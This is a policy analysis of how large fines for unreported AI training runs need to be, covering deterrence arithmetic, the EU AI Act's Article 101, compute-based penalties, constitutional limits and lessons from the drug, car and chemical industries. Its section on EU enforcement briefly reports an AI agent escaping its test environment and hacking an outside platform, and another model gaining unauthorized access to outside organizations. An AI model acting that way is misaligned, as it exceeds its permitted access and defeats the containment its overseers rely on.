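Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that timely notice of the run would have prevented a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm from the late report is then $10 million, and with a 20% chance of being fined, the fine should be $50 million. The developer with a $40 million gain would still stay silent, because its expected penalty would be only $10 million. Deterring it would take a fine of more than $200 million. If the chance of preventing the disaster were 1 in 1,000, the harm-based fine would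 be $500 million, which would deter this developer but not one with a $400 million gain.

For a reporting duty, prevention is the better aim, because the government wants the report so that it can judge the danger itself. A developer that keeps quiet when its gain seems larger than the harm makes that judgment for the government, using facts that only the developer has. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some scholars would not count an offender's gain as a benefit to society, and say that on this view the law should aim for stronger and possibly complete deterrence.

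Polinsky and Shavell (1993) point out in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that a fine based on the gain can fail to deter if a court underestimates the gain even slightly. If a violation brings in $1,000 and the court puts the gain at $950, the company pays $950 and keeps $50, however much harm it does. In the hypothetical case, if officials estimated the $400 million gain at $380 million, they would set the fine at $1.9 billion. The expected penalty would be $380 million, leaving the developer $20 million ahead.

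Polinsky and Shavell prefer fines based on harm because a moderate error matters little when the harm is far larger than the gain. That advantage shrinks when estimates of the harm differ tenfold, as they do under the two disaster probabilities above. A legislature could still aim to prevent violations, and allow for error, by setting the maximum fine well above its best estimate of g / p.

### Objections to the formula

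In a large company, engineers count the operations, lawyers decide whether to file and executives set the release date, and perhaps none of them ever estimates the chance of a fine. The Cato Institute brief disputes the view that only a huge fine will therefore get the attention of senior managers. It argues that a profitable company will give the task to someone more junior, just as a grocery chain has an assistant manager check for slippery floors. This is convincing for a routine filing, which a compliance officer can handle, but less so for deliberate concealment, because the executives who want to hide the run may be the officer's bosses. The formula is best read as a minimum, because a fine must exceed it before anyone in the company can argue that complying would save money, and even then the argument may not win.

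Bad publicity and nervous investors might cost a developer more than the fine, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the loss of reputation to the fine. With a $40 million gain from a breach and a 20% probability of a fine, the two together must exceed $200 million to deter. If the developer would lose $150 million in business, a fine of just over $50 million is enough. The public might also learn of a breach that never leads to a fine. If the chance of exposure were 40%, the expected loss of business would be $60 million, which is more than the gain, and the developer would comply without any fine.

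Deterring a violation that gains a company $400 million would take a far larger loss of reputation, and the government cannot set the size of that loss. Customers who choose a model for its abilities may not care about a late filing, and investors may welcome an early release. The risk to reputation is therefore a reason to publish proven violations, but a poor reason to keep the maximum fine low.

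Very large fines could also make developers too cautious. The Cato Institute brief compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors who fear lawsuits order tests that aren't worth their cost. A developer afraid of a $2 billion fine might report every run above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The direct cost would be small, since at most 15 companies would be involved and the paperwork is cheap, but officials might overlook one dangerous run among hundreds of harmless ones. More would be lost if developers gave up useful research because a run might cross the threshold.

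Clear rules for counting operations would reduce this caution and also strengthen deterrence. If a developer that complies still has a 5% chance of a mistaken fine, breaking the law raises its risk of a fine only from 5% to 20%. Deterring a violation that gains the developer $40 million then takes a fine of about $267 million, up from $200 million if compliant developers were never fined.

A larger fine also makes hiding a violation more valuable. Cutting the chance of a sanction from 20% to 10% saves a developer $20 million on average if the fine is $200 million, and $200 million if the fine is $2 billion. A developer could spend part of that saving on splitting up runs or disguising records. If this cut the chance to 10%, the fine needed to deter a $400 million gain would double to $4 billion. Polinsky and Shavell add that juries may be less willing to convict when the penalty is severe.

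The law can discourage concealment by punishing it more heavily than lateness. If a late report and a false one both carried a $2 billion fine, a developer that had already missed the deadline would risk no larger fine by lying. Cutting the fine for lateness would restore its reason to tell the truth, but could make the original breach profitable again. It is safer to keep that fine above g / p, the gain from the breach divided by the probability of detection, and add a further penalty for false reports and destroyed records.

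## Fines scaled to revenue or to compute

A legislature has to set fines before it knows who will break the law or what they will gain. If it chooses a fixed sum, the fine may be too small to deter violations. It can instead tie the fine to something that tends to grow with the stakes, such as the company's revenue, its gain from the breach, or the compute used in the unreported run.

A fixed sum reflects how serious the breach seemed to legislators when they passed the law. It is the simplest basis to apply because nobody has to prove a profit or a count of operations, and a company cannot lower it by rearranging its accounts. But the same maximum applies to every company, whatever its size or motive. A maximum just high enough to stop the hypothetical developer from hiding a run for a $40 million gain would be a tenth of what is needed when the gain is $400 million. That same maximum could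 ruin a small laboratory whose engineer miscounted operations.

### Revenue and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the closest working example of a revenue-based fine, because it also requires companies to report large models. Under the *Article 52* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 2026, a provider (a company that puts a model on the EU market) must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model reaches "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the threshold in several US laws.

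The provider must give notice within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition, or of the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* attributes the second date to the fact that developers plan training carefully and allocate compute in advance. A developer that approves the budget for a run far above the threshold already knows the run will cross it, so notice can fall due before training starts.

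A provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) despite its compute. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, the Commission can classify the model as posing a systemic risk on its own initiative. By not notifying, the provider therefore delays the heavier duties for systemic-risk models, but avoids them only if the Commission never learns of the model.

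According to the European Commission, the Act covers providers, wherever they are based, that place models on the EU market. A US developer that trains a model purely for internal use could argue that it has no duty to give notice. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a company's testing environment.

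The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover (revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an information request or answers it misleadingly, does not take a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A careless miscount could therefore bring a fine in Europe, but it would not be an offense under the US Defense Production Act.

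Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for all four kinds of conduct, though some accounts of the Act give higher or lower figures. The 7% maximum belongs to Article 99 and applies to banned practices, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1%, rather than 3%, for failing to answer an information request.

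For the hypothetical developer, 3% of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. At a 20% chance of a sanction, that fine deters breaches that gain the developer up to $300 million, so it would deter the $40 million breach but not the $400 million one. Deterring the larger breach would take about a 27% chance of a sanction. The maximum fine is the same for a report 300 days late as for one 30 days late, though the Commission must consider the duration when it chooses the amount.

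Revenue is hard to understate, because auditors check it and most companies want investors to see a high figure. A developer has a better chance of lowering the fine by disputing whose revenue counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", whereas Article 99 refers to an "undertaking", which in EU competition law can cover a whole corporate group. If the developer moved its AI work into a subsidiary with $100 million in revenue and a court counted only the subsidiary, the maximum fine would fall from $1.5 billion to €15 million. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out this result under the EU's privacy law in 2023, but that law, like Article 99, uses the word "undertaking". California avoids the dispute by including affiliates' revenue when it decides whether a developer is large enough to fine.

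The "preceding financial year" could be the year before the breach or the year before the Commission's decision. If a developer's revenue grew from $5 billion to $50 billion between those two years, the maximum fine would be $150 million on the first reading and $1.5 billion on the second.

Fines are capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A new laboratory with no revenue that spends €1 billion of its investors' money on a training run would risk a fine of at most 1.5% of the run's cost.

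### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Before then, the office held technical discussions with providers about their compliance, according to the Commission. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement, along with a complaint form, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

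The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

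The Commission has since concentrated on two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office sent both companies requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their security (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A Commission spokesman had warned in September that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

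The Commission has not announced any fines under Article 101. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing one. The limitation period is five years, and each information request restarts it, up to a normal limit of ten years. For a continuing breach, the five years begin when the breach stops.

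Staffing may limit enforcement more than time does. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, according to an open letter to EU leaders summarized by Uuk. Its signatories want the EU to develop ways to verify those declarations, including the compute figures, and to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Until the EU can check the figures, a provider that understates its compute runs little risk of the 3% fine.

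### Ceilings and actual fines in Europe

Experience with other EU laws suggests that a provider can expect to pay much less than the maximum. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The largest fine by the end of 2025 was €1.2 billion, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year, or roughly a quarter of the maximum.

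The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of annual revenue for a first infringement. The largest fine under that law by the end of 2025 was €500 million, against Apple. That was about 0.15% of Apple's annual revenue and less than 2% of the maximum. Fortune (2026) reported that fines on technology companies ran to billions of euros in a single week of July 2026.

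If the Commission fined the hypothetical developer a quarter of the maximum, as in the Meta case, the developer would pay $375 million. With a 20% chance of having to pay, that would deter gains of up to $75 million. If the fine were the same share of the maximum as Apple's, it would be about $22 million and would deter gains of only about $4 million. Regulators have good reason to stay below the maximum, since they need to keep the heaviest fines for the worst conduct. The Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act.

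### A multiple of the gain

A fine set as a multiple of the gain from a breach does not need a proxy such as revenue. To deter the breach, the multiple has to be greater than 1 / p, where p is the chance of a sanction, so at a 20% chance it must be more than five. The US alternative fine for federal crimes is twice the gain, which is enough only when the chance of a sanction is above 50%. In the hypothetical case, that fine would be $80 million or $800 million, and neither would deter the breach.

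As with the alternative fine, it is hard to prove what the developer gained by not filing. The developer can keep release plans out of writing, argue that the extra sales would have come later anyway, or sell the new model in a bundle that hides the model's earnings. A developer that stays silent to avoid a 5% risk of a court order may have no visible gain, because its accounts don't record avoided risks.

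A law could treat all sales of the unreported model before the filing date as gain unless the developer proves otherwise. If the hypothetical model had been on sale for 30 days when the developer filed the report, at $13.7 million a day, the presumed gain would be about $411 million. The Commission uses a comparable shortcut in antitrust cases, multiplying a percentage of the sales that the infringement affected by the number of years it lasted. But officials would most want to find an unreported run before the model went on sale, and the presumed gain would then be zero.

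### A charge on compute

A fine based on compute scales with the size of the training run, whether or not the developer has sold anything. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, or 7.2 × 10^17 per dollar, so the hypothetical developer's $1 billion bought about 7.2 × 10^26 operations.

The law could set the fine at a percentage of the training run's cost. At 100%, the developer would owe $1 billion, enough to deter gains of up to $200 million. A rate of 200% would match US export law, which allows a penalty of twice the value of a transaction. Alternatively, the law could base the fine on the number of operations used. At $20 million for every 10^25 operations, the developer would owe $1.44 billion, close to the EU maximum.

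Charging per operation has one advantage over charging a percentage of a run's cost, which is that the fine does not shrink when cheaper chips make the same run less expensive. More efficient algorithms would shrink both kinds of fine.

Compute figures are easier to dispute than revenue, because no financial auditor signs them. A developer could leave out failed attempts or the compute it used to generate training data. If the fine depends on the cost of the run, a developer that owns its chips could count only electricity and wear, which might turn a $1 billion run into a $400 million one. A law could prevent this by valuing every chip-hour at a published market price. If logs are missing, the law could presume that the cluster ran at its theoretical maximum for the whole period. A developer whose chips ran at 40% of that maximum would then pay for 2.5 times the operations it performed,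 so it would have a strong reason to keep its records.

The table compares the four bases for two companies that each spend $1 billion on a run and gain $40 million by hiding it. It uses the maximum fine in each case, and the last column assumes a 20% chance of a sanction.

| Basis for the fine | Developer with $50 billion in revenue | Laboratory with no revenue | Largest gain the developer's fine could deter |
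|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | €15 million | $300 million |
| Twice the gain | $80 million | $80 million | None |
| Full compute cost of the run | $1 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |

A fine based on revenue can be too low for a developer that earns little, and a fine based on compute can be too low for one that earns a lot, so a law could use whichever is higher. If the EU replaced its €15 million alternative with the cost of the run, the maximum fine would be $1 billion for the laboratory and still $1.5 billion for the large developer. The laboratory might be unable to pay because it had already spent the money on chips, but its investors would have reason to ask about the filing beforehand.

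### The Excessive Fines Clause

In the United States, a fine of this size would also face a constitutional challenge. The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines", and the leading case on its meaning concerned a failure to report. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash. He could legally take the money abroad, but he had to declare any sum above $10,000 and did not. The government asked for the full $357,144, as the law then required.

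In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that taking the full amount would be unconstitutional. The majority held that a punitive forfeiture is a fine, and that it is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. Bajakajian's only offense was failing to report the money. It came from a lawful source and he was taking it to repay a lawful debt, so he was not one of the drug traffickers or tax evaders Congress had in mind. The sentencing guidelines capped his fine at $5,000, about a seventieth of the forfeiture. If his offense had gone undetected, the government would have lost only the information that the cash had left the country.

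A developer could apply most of this reasoning to its own case. Training a large model is legal, and a late report deprives the government only of information. Congress has treated the breach as minor, since the one federal reporting duty so far carried a default maximum fine of $200,000 for a company. A $1.5 billion fine would be 7,500 times as large. A revenue-based fine has a further weakness, because the Court compared the forfeiture with the offense and not with Bajakajian's wealth. Even the compute-based fine is vulnerable, because a charge equal to the full cost of an unreported run closely resembles the forfeiture of all the unreported cash.

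The government's best reply is that the information is worth far more here because officials could use it to prevent great harm. Frontier developers are also the companies such a law would target. The four dissenting justices in *Bajakajian* similarly argued that cash reports mattered because they helped expose serious crime. The majority also said that courts should give legislatures considerable deference in setting punishments, but it still rejected the one Congress had chosen.

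The strength of this reply depends on how likely the report is to prevent a disaster. If timely notice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm from failing to report would be $10 million. With a 20% chance of a sanction, that would justify a fine of $50 million, one-thirtieth of $1.5 billion. The full $1.5 billion would be justified only if notice had about a 1 in 330 chance of preventing the disaster. A court would probably not attempt this calculation, but Congress could strengthen its position by explaining in the law what harm the reports are meant to prevent.

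Later cases on undeclared foreign bank accounts give the government some support. For a willful failure to report an account, US law allows a penalty of up to half the balance or about $100,000, whichever is greater. One federal appeals court held in 2022 that such a penalty is not a "fine" under the Eighth Amendment. Another disagreed in 2024 and applied the *Bajakajian* test to the penalties against a man with several accounts. It struck down $300,000 in penalties on one small account, where the fixed sum far exceeded the balance, but upheld about $12 million on the others. A penalty scaled to what was concealed may therefore be easier to defend than a high fixed minimum.

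It is also unsettled whether companies can invoke the Excessive Fines Clause. The Supreme Court left the question open in 1989, and Colorado's highest court decided in 2019 that they can. A cautious legislature would assume they can and set the maximum fine according to fault. An engineer's honest miscount looks much like Bajakajian's offense, and a billion-dollar fine for it would be hard to defend. Executives who hid a run because they knew the model would alarm officials would find it much harder to argue that they had merely failed to file a form.

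## What fines have achieved for reporting duties in other industries

No government has fined a company for failing to report an AI training run, so evidence on whether such fines work has to come from other industries. US law requires drug companies to publish the results of clinical trials, carmakers to report safety defects, and chemical companies to report signs that a product may be dangerous. As with a training run, the company holds the information, and filing a report is a small burden compared with the harm that disclosure may do to the business.

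### Clinical trials

A 2007 law requires the sponsor of a clinical trial (the organization in charge of it) to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. For most trials, the deadline is one year after the sponsor collects the last data on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late, which is close to the rate the FRONTIER Act would set for developing a model without a registration.

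The detailed rules took almost ten years to appear, and the first trial results under them were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) used copies of the whole registry from March 2018 to September 2019. Of 316,342 registered trials, it identified 4,209 whose results were due, leaving out trials whose status was unclear. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these and on time or late for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 with no results. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. The paper estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but found no sign that the agency had imposed any.

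The FDA has since become more active but not much stricter. In March 2026 it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 sponsors and researchers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The agency found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had not reported results, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The share was 36.2% in 2019, but the two counts select trials differently, so the improvement may not be real.

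FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. As of July 2026, the public list in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* showed no fines for any of the eight. The FDA sends a formal notice only if it finds a violation after the preliminary one, so the small number of formal notices could mean that most sponsors complied or that the agency did not pursue them. According to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, a spokesperson said the 2026 reminders were meant to promote voluntary compliance.

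Sponsors reported nearly two-thirds of their trials even though the chance of paying a fine was close to zero, so they were not responding only to fines. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other nonprofit sponsors. The sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help. US government sponsors did worst, reporting only 31.4% of their trials on time.

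Frontier developers resemble the large drug companies, so most of them would probably file routine reports even if the fines were weak. The trial data give less assurance that they wouldn't deliberately withhold a report. Once a trial's results were overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave them unreported. They may have been holding back results they disliked, but the study did not test for motive.

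The registry also makes violations far easier to detect than they would be for AI, because anyone can see that a registered trial has no results. An unreported training run leaves no such empty entry. An AI regulator would therefore have to find violations before it could even get to the point where the FDA stopped.

### Vehicle defects

Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. General Motors (GM) admitted breaking this rule over an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the airbags. *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) linked the defect to 13 deaths and 31 crashes, and reported that GM had known of the problem for more than ten years.

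NHTSA had reviewed airbag failures in these cars in 2007 and 2010, but each time decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation. GM had not told the agency about the switch, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014). GM's failure to report therefore contributed to both decisions not to investigate.

GM paid $35 million for reporting the defect late, the most the law allowed. NHTSA's *General Motors Consent Order* (2014) treated the whole delay as one "related series of violations", so a much shorter delay could have drawn the same fine as GM's ten-year one. GM also owed $7,000 a day for answering NHTSA's questions late. The main fine equaled about two hours of GM's 2013 revenue of $155 billion, or $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars in the US recall. If putting off the repair was worth more than $16 a car, GM would have gained from the delay even if it had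 been certain to be fined.

In the five years ending with the GM settlement, NHTSA obtained $124.5 million in fines from carmakers that had reported defects late. But GM's failure to report began long before most of those cases, and the $35 million maximum had applied only since October 2013. The GM case is therefore weak evidence about how a carmaker responds to regular fines, though it does show that the earlier, lower maximum failed to make GM report on time.

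The Department of Transportation asked Congress to raise the maximum fine to $300 million. In December 2015 Congress set it at $105 million, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $139 million by 2025. Carmakers had begun to report more before Congress acted. In 2014 they recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States, more than twice the previous record. The increase can't be attributed to the fine alone, because GM also faced congressional hearings, lawsuits and a criminal investigation that it later settled for $900 million.

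Carmakers still reported late under the higher maximum penalty. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million, with only $65 million due immediately, for recalling cars with faulty rear cameras too slowly and giving NHTSA incomplete information. Nobody knows how many defects carmakers have never reported, so these cases cannot show whether late reports have become rarer.

Carmaking is the closest match to frontier AI in structure, because in both industries a few rich companies hold nearly all the evidence. But a defective car eventually leads to crashes, warranty claims and lawsuits. A hidden training run may produce nothing outsiders can see until the model goes on sale, and perhaps nothing at all if the company uses the model only internally.

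### Chemical hazards

A chemical company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1981 DuPont had evidence from pregnant workers that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon products, passes from mother to fetus, but it did not report this. The EPA found out in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sent the agency documents from the lawsuit.

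At up to $27,500 a day for nearly 20 years, the theoretical maximum for this one violation was $183.8 million. In 2005 DuPont settled it and seven other alleged violations for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects. Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont’s Alleged Failure*, a memorandum from the EPA's head of enforcement, explains why the agency accepted so much less:

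- The EPA's penalty policy reserved the full daily rate for silence that had directly disrupted the agency's work on a risk. If a judge found no such disruption, the figure would fall to $6.1 million. No judge had ever awarded the full daily rate for a breach of this duty.
- If a court counted only the five years before the EPA filed its complaint, the maximum would be $16.6 million. If it held that the whole claim was too old, DuPont would owe nothing for it.
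- On a second violation, over drinking water, the EPA had confused matters itself by running an amnesty program whose terms the judge could not make sense of.

The settlement was 5.6% of the theoretical maximum for the first violation alone. At that rate, the FRONTIER Act's $300 million penalty for a report 300 days late would fall to about $17 million. With a 20% chance of a sanction, this would deter only violations worth less than about $3.3 million to the violator.

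The EPA thought the settlement was large enough to be a deterrent. It was the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history and more than ten times its previous record for breaches of this duty, but it equaled only about three hours of DuPont's sales. The EPA calculated that DuPont's financial benefit from the main violations was much smaller than the penalty, but a calculation based mainly on the cost of filing would leave out what the company gained by not disclosing a hazard.

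Companies responded to enforcement by reporting more. Nakayama described a significant increase in information from industry after the EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, well before anyone knew the size of the penalty. He gave no figures, and he was judging his own agency's work. DuPont's later conduct is better evidence. In 2006 it told the EPA about 176 toxicity studies it had not submitted, including 57 that the law required it to report. A DuPont spokesman told the Center for Public Integrity that the 2005 case had led to these disclosures by revealing that the company was using the wrong criteria. DuPont settled the 57 violations in December 2010 for $3.3 million, or about $58,000 a study.

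A first case against an AI developer could have a similar effect by showing every company how the regulator interprets the rules. It would have less effect on a company that understands the rules and has decided not to report. DuPont had already reached three settlements over chemical reporting before the one in 2005, and the EPA learned of the 1981 data only because someone outside the company had a reason to look for it.

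### Facebook's $5 billion fine

The best-known example of a much larger fine is the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in July 2019 for misleading users about their privacy. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, yet the share price rose by almost 2% on July 12, when news of the settlement broke, adding about $10 billion to the company's value. Critics took this as proof that the fine was too small.

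The share price is poor evidence for that. Prices respond to surprises, and in April Facebook had told investors to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion. If investors expected $4 billion, the July news added only $1 billion to the expected fine, less than 0.2% of the company's value of about $585 billion. Ordinary daily movements are larger. Investors may also have been relieved that the FTC had not restricted the company's advertising business. The April announcement would be a better test, but it came with strong quarterly results, and the shares rose about 6% the next day.

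A rising share price also does not show that breaking the rules made financial sense for Facebook. That depends on how much Facebook gained from the violations and how likely it had thought a fine was, and neither is public. The price does show that investors did not expect the fine to harm the business much. Bad publicity had moved the price far more. Facebook lost more than $35 billion in value in one day in March 2018, when newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. But the shares recovered within two months, so even that loss may not have deterred managers for long.

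In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the terms of the 2019 settlement, which Meta denied. The accusation doesn't prove the fine failed, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

The next table scales each fine to the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, based on the fined company's revenue in the year before the settlement. The last column assumes a 20% chance of a sanction.

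| Fine | Share of annual revenue | Equivalent for the developer | Largest gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2014: $35 million | 0.02% | $11 million | $2.3 million |
| DuPont, 2005: $10.25 million | 0.04% | $19 million | $3.8 million |
| Ford, 2024: up to $165 million | 0.09% | $47 million | $9.4 million |
| Facebook, 2019: $5 billion | 9% | $4.5 billion | $900 million |

Only a fine about as large as Facebook's would deter the $40 million breach, and it would also deter the $400 million one. US regulators have obtained a fine large enough for a developer of this size once, but in unusual circumstances. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It could fine Facebook because the company had broken a formal privacy order it accepted in 2012. A developer that hid its first training run would not already be under such an order.

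### Studies of many companies

Individual cases attract attention because something went badly wrong, so they may make fines look less effective than they are. Research on pollution, where regulators have inspected and fined thousands of plants, is more favorable. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed this work and found that enforcement reduces later violations at the targeted company and at others, and also cuts pollution. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, plants generally responded as much to inspections as to formal penalties, and some that already met the legal limits cut their pollution further.

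A fine can strongly deter companies that weren't fined. One additional fine for water pollution cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, and other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant. But factories usually measure and report their own discharges into water, so regulators can find many violations in those reports. The research therefore shows the effect of fines when an agency already has the information, while a duty to report training runs exists because the agency lacks it.

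Across corporate offenses in general, the evidence is weaker. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only measure that had a significant effect on companies by itself, and only in some types of study. Combinations of several measures had a consistent effect. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by largely the same team, gives average effects for studies that compared companies at one point in time. In the table, a positive number means less offending, and a range that includes zero means there may be no effect.

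| Measure | Type of result | Number of results | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
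| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The difference between groups is measured in standard deviations, so 0.871 is a large effect. A correlation of 0.114 is small and explains about 1% of the variation in offending. The two results for regulatory policy are in opposite directions, perhaps because agencies inspect companies they already suspect and inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. Both make inspections appear to cause offending. The same problem could hide a real effect of fines. But Simpson and colleagues found that older and less rigorous studies tended to show more deterrence, which is a reason to doubt the results that show it.

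Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, considers the 2016 conclusions credible within the limits of the data and emphasizes the importance of inspections. In *How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij and Fine argue from research on crime in general that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and that punishment may not deter at all until its probability passes some threshold. If they are right, p × f is too simple a measure of deterrence. A 1% chance of a $4 billion fine would deter less than a 20% chance of a $200 million fine, although both have an expected value of $40 million. The clinical-trial record fits this view. Van Rooij and Fine also report that agencies often fail to collect the fines they impose, with the Justice Department collecting only 4%, though a rich developer would find it harder than most offenders to claim it cannot pay.

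Research on the largest companies is discouraging. *Sanctioning corporate crime* examined fines on the 50 US companies with the highest revenue from 2016 to 2020. The companies averaged about 12 violations a year, and all of them offended again within the five years. A company with thousands of sites will break some rule every year, so the count is weak evidence of whether fines prevented worse violations. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* notes that the government does not measure rates of corporate crime, so the study used substitutes such as consumer and whistleblower complaints. It found that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders but pay smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue.

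*Profitable Misconduct* (2026) gives two reasons for weak enforcement that apply directly to frontier developers. Politicians may protect companies they consider important, and a rich company can make a case too expensive for an agency with fewer resources. Both pressures would be strong if the government relied on a developer's models for defense or other public work.

At most about 15 companies would be under the duty, so all of them would hear of the first fine immediately, and it could influence the others at least as quickly as a fine on one polluting plant influences other plants. But if every company filed a clean report the following quarter, the regulator would need an independent check to tell whether the fine had persuaded them to comply, they had been complying all along, or one of them was still hiding a run.

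## How a fine is counted, timed and imposed

The maximum fine in a law usually applies to a single violation. The amount a developer owes also depends on how many violations a court counts, whether the government sues in time and, since 2024, whether the developer can put its case to a jury.

### What counts as one violation

Suppose a developer omits three training runs and two clusters from one quarterly filing, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The developer would owe up to $1 million if a court counts the filing as one violation, and up to $5 million if the court counts each omitted item separately.

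If the law sets one fine per faulty filing, a developer that has already left out one run pays nothing extra for leaving out another. A fine per run fixes that but multiplies the penalty for an honest mistake, because an engineer who counts operations wrongly will probably do so for every run. A fine per model favors a developer that trains one enormous model in several runs. A fine per cluster depends on where the machines are. Biden's order defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, so a developer that moved half of them to a second site could double its fine, or escape it if each half fell below the threshold.

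If a law doesn't define what counts as one violation, the maximum fine can be disputed, as happened in a US case over foreign bank accounts. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them once a year. Alexandru Bittner, a US citizen, lived in Romania for years without knowing about the duty and filed his reports late. The law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for "any violation", according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Bittner v. United States*. The government counted one violation per unreported account per year, 272 over five years, and fined him $2.72 million. Bittner counted one violation per annual report, five in all, for a maximum of $50,000, according to Taft's *In Bittner v. United States, Supreme Court Delivers Non-Willful FBAR Penalty Relief*.

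In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Bittner. The law required a report, so failing to file a proper one was a single violation, however many accounts went unreported. The law's wording was unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* describes how two federal appeals courts had already disagreed about it. Ballotpedia's *Bittner v. United States* lists the four dissenters as Justices Barrett, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan, who often disagree on other questions.

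In *Bittner*, the government lost 98% of the fine because the law's wording was vague, and the ruling came more than ten years after the last report was due. If Congress punished "any violation" of a duty to file quarterly reports on training runs, a court following *Bittner* would probably count violations per filing.

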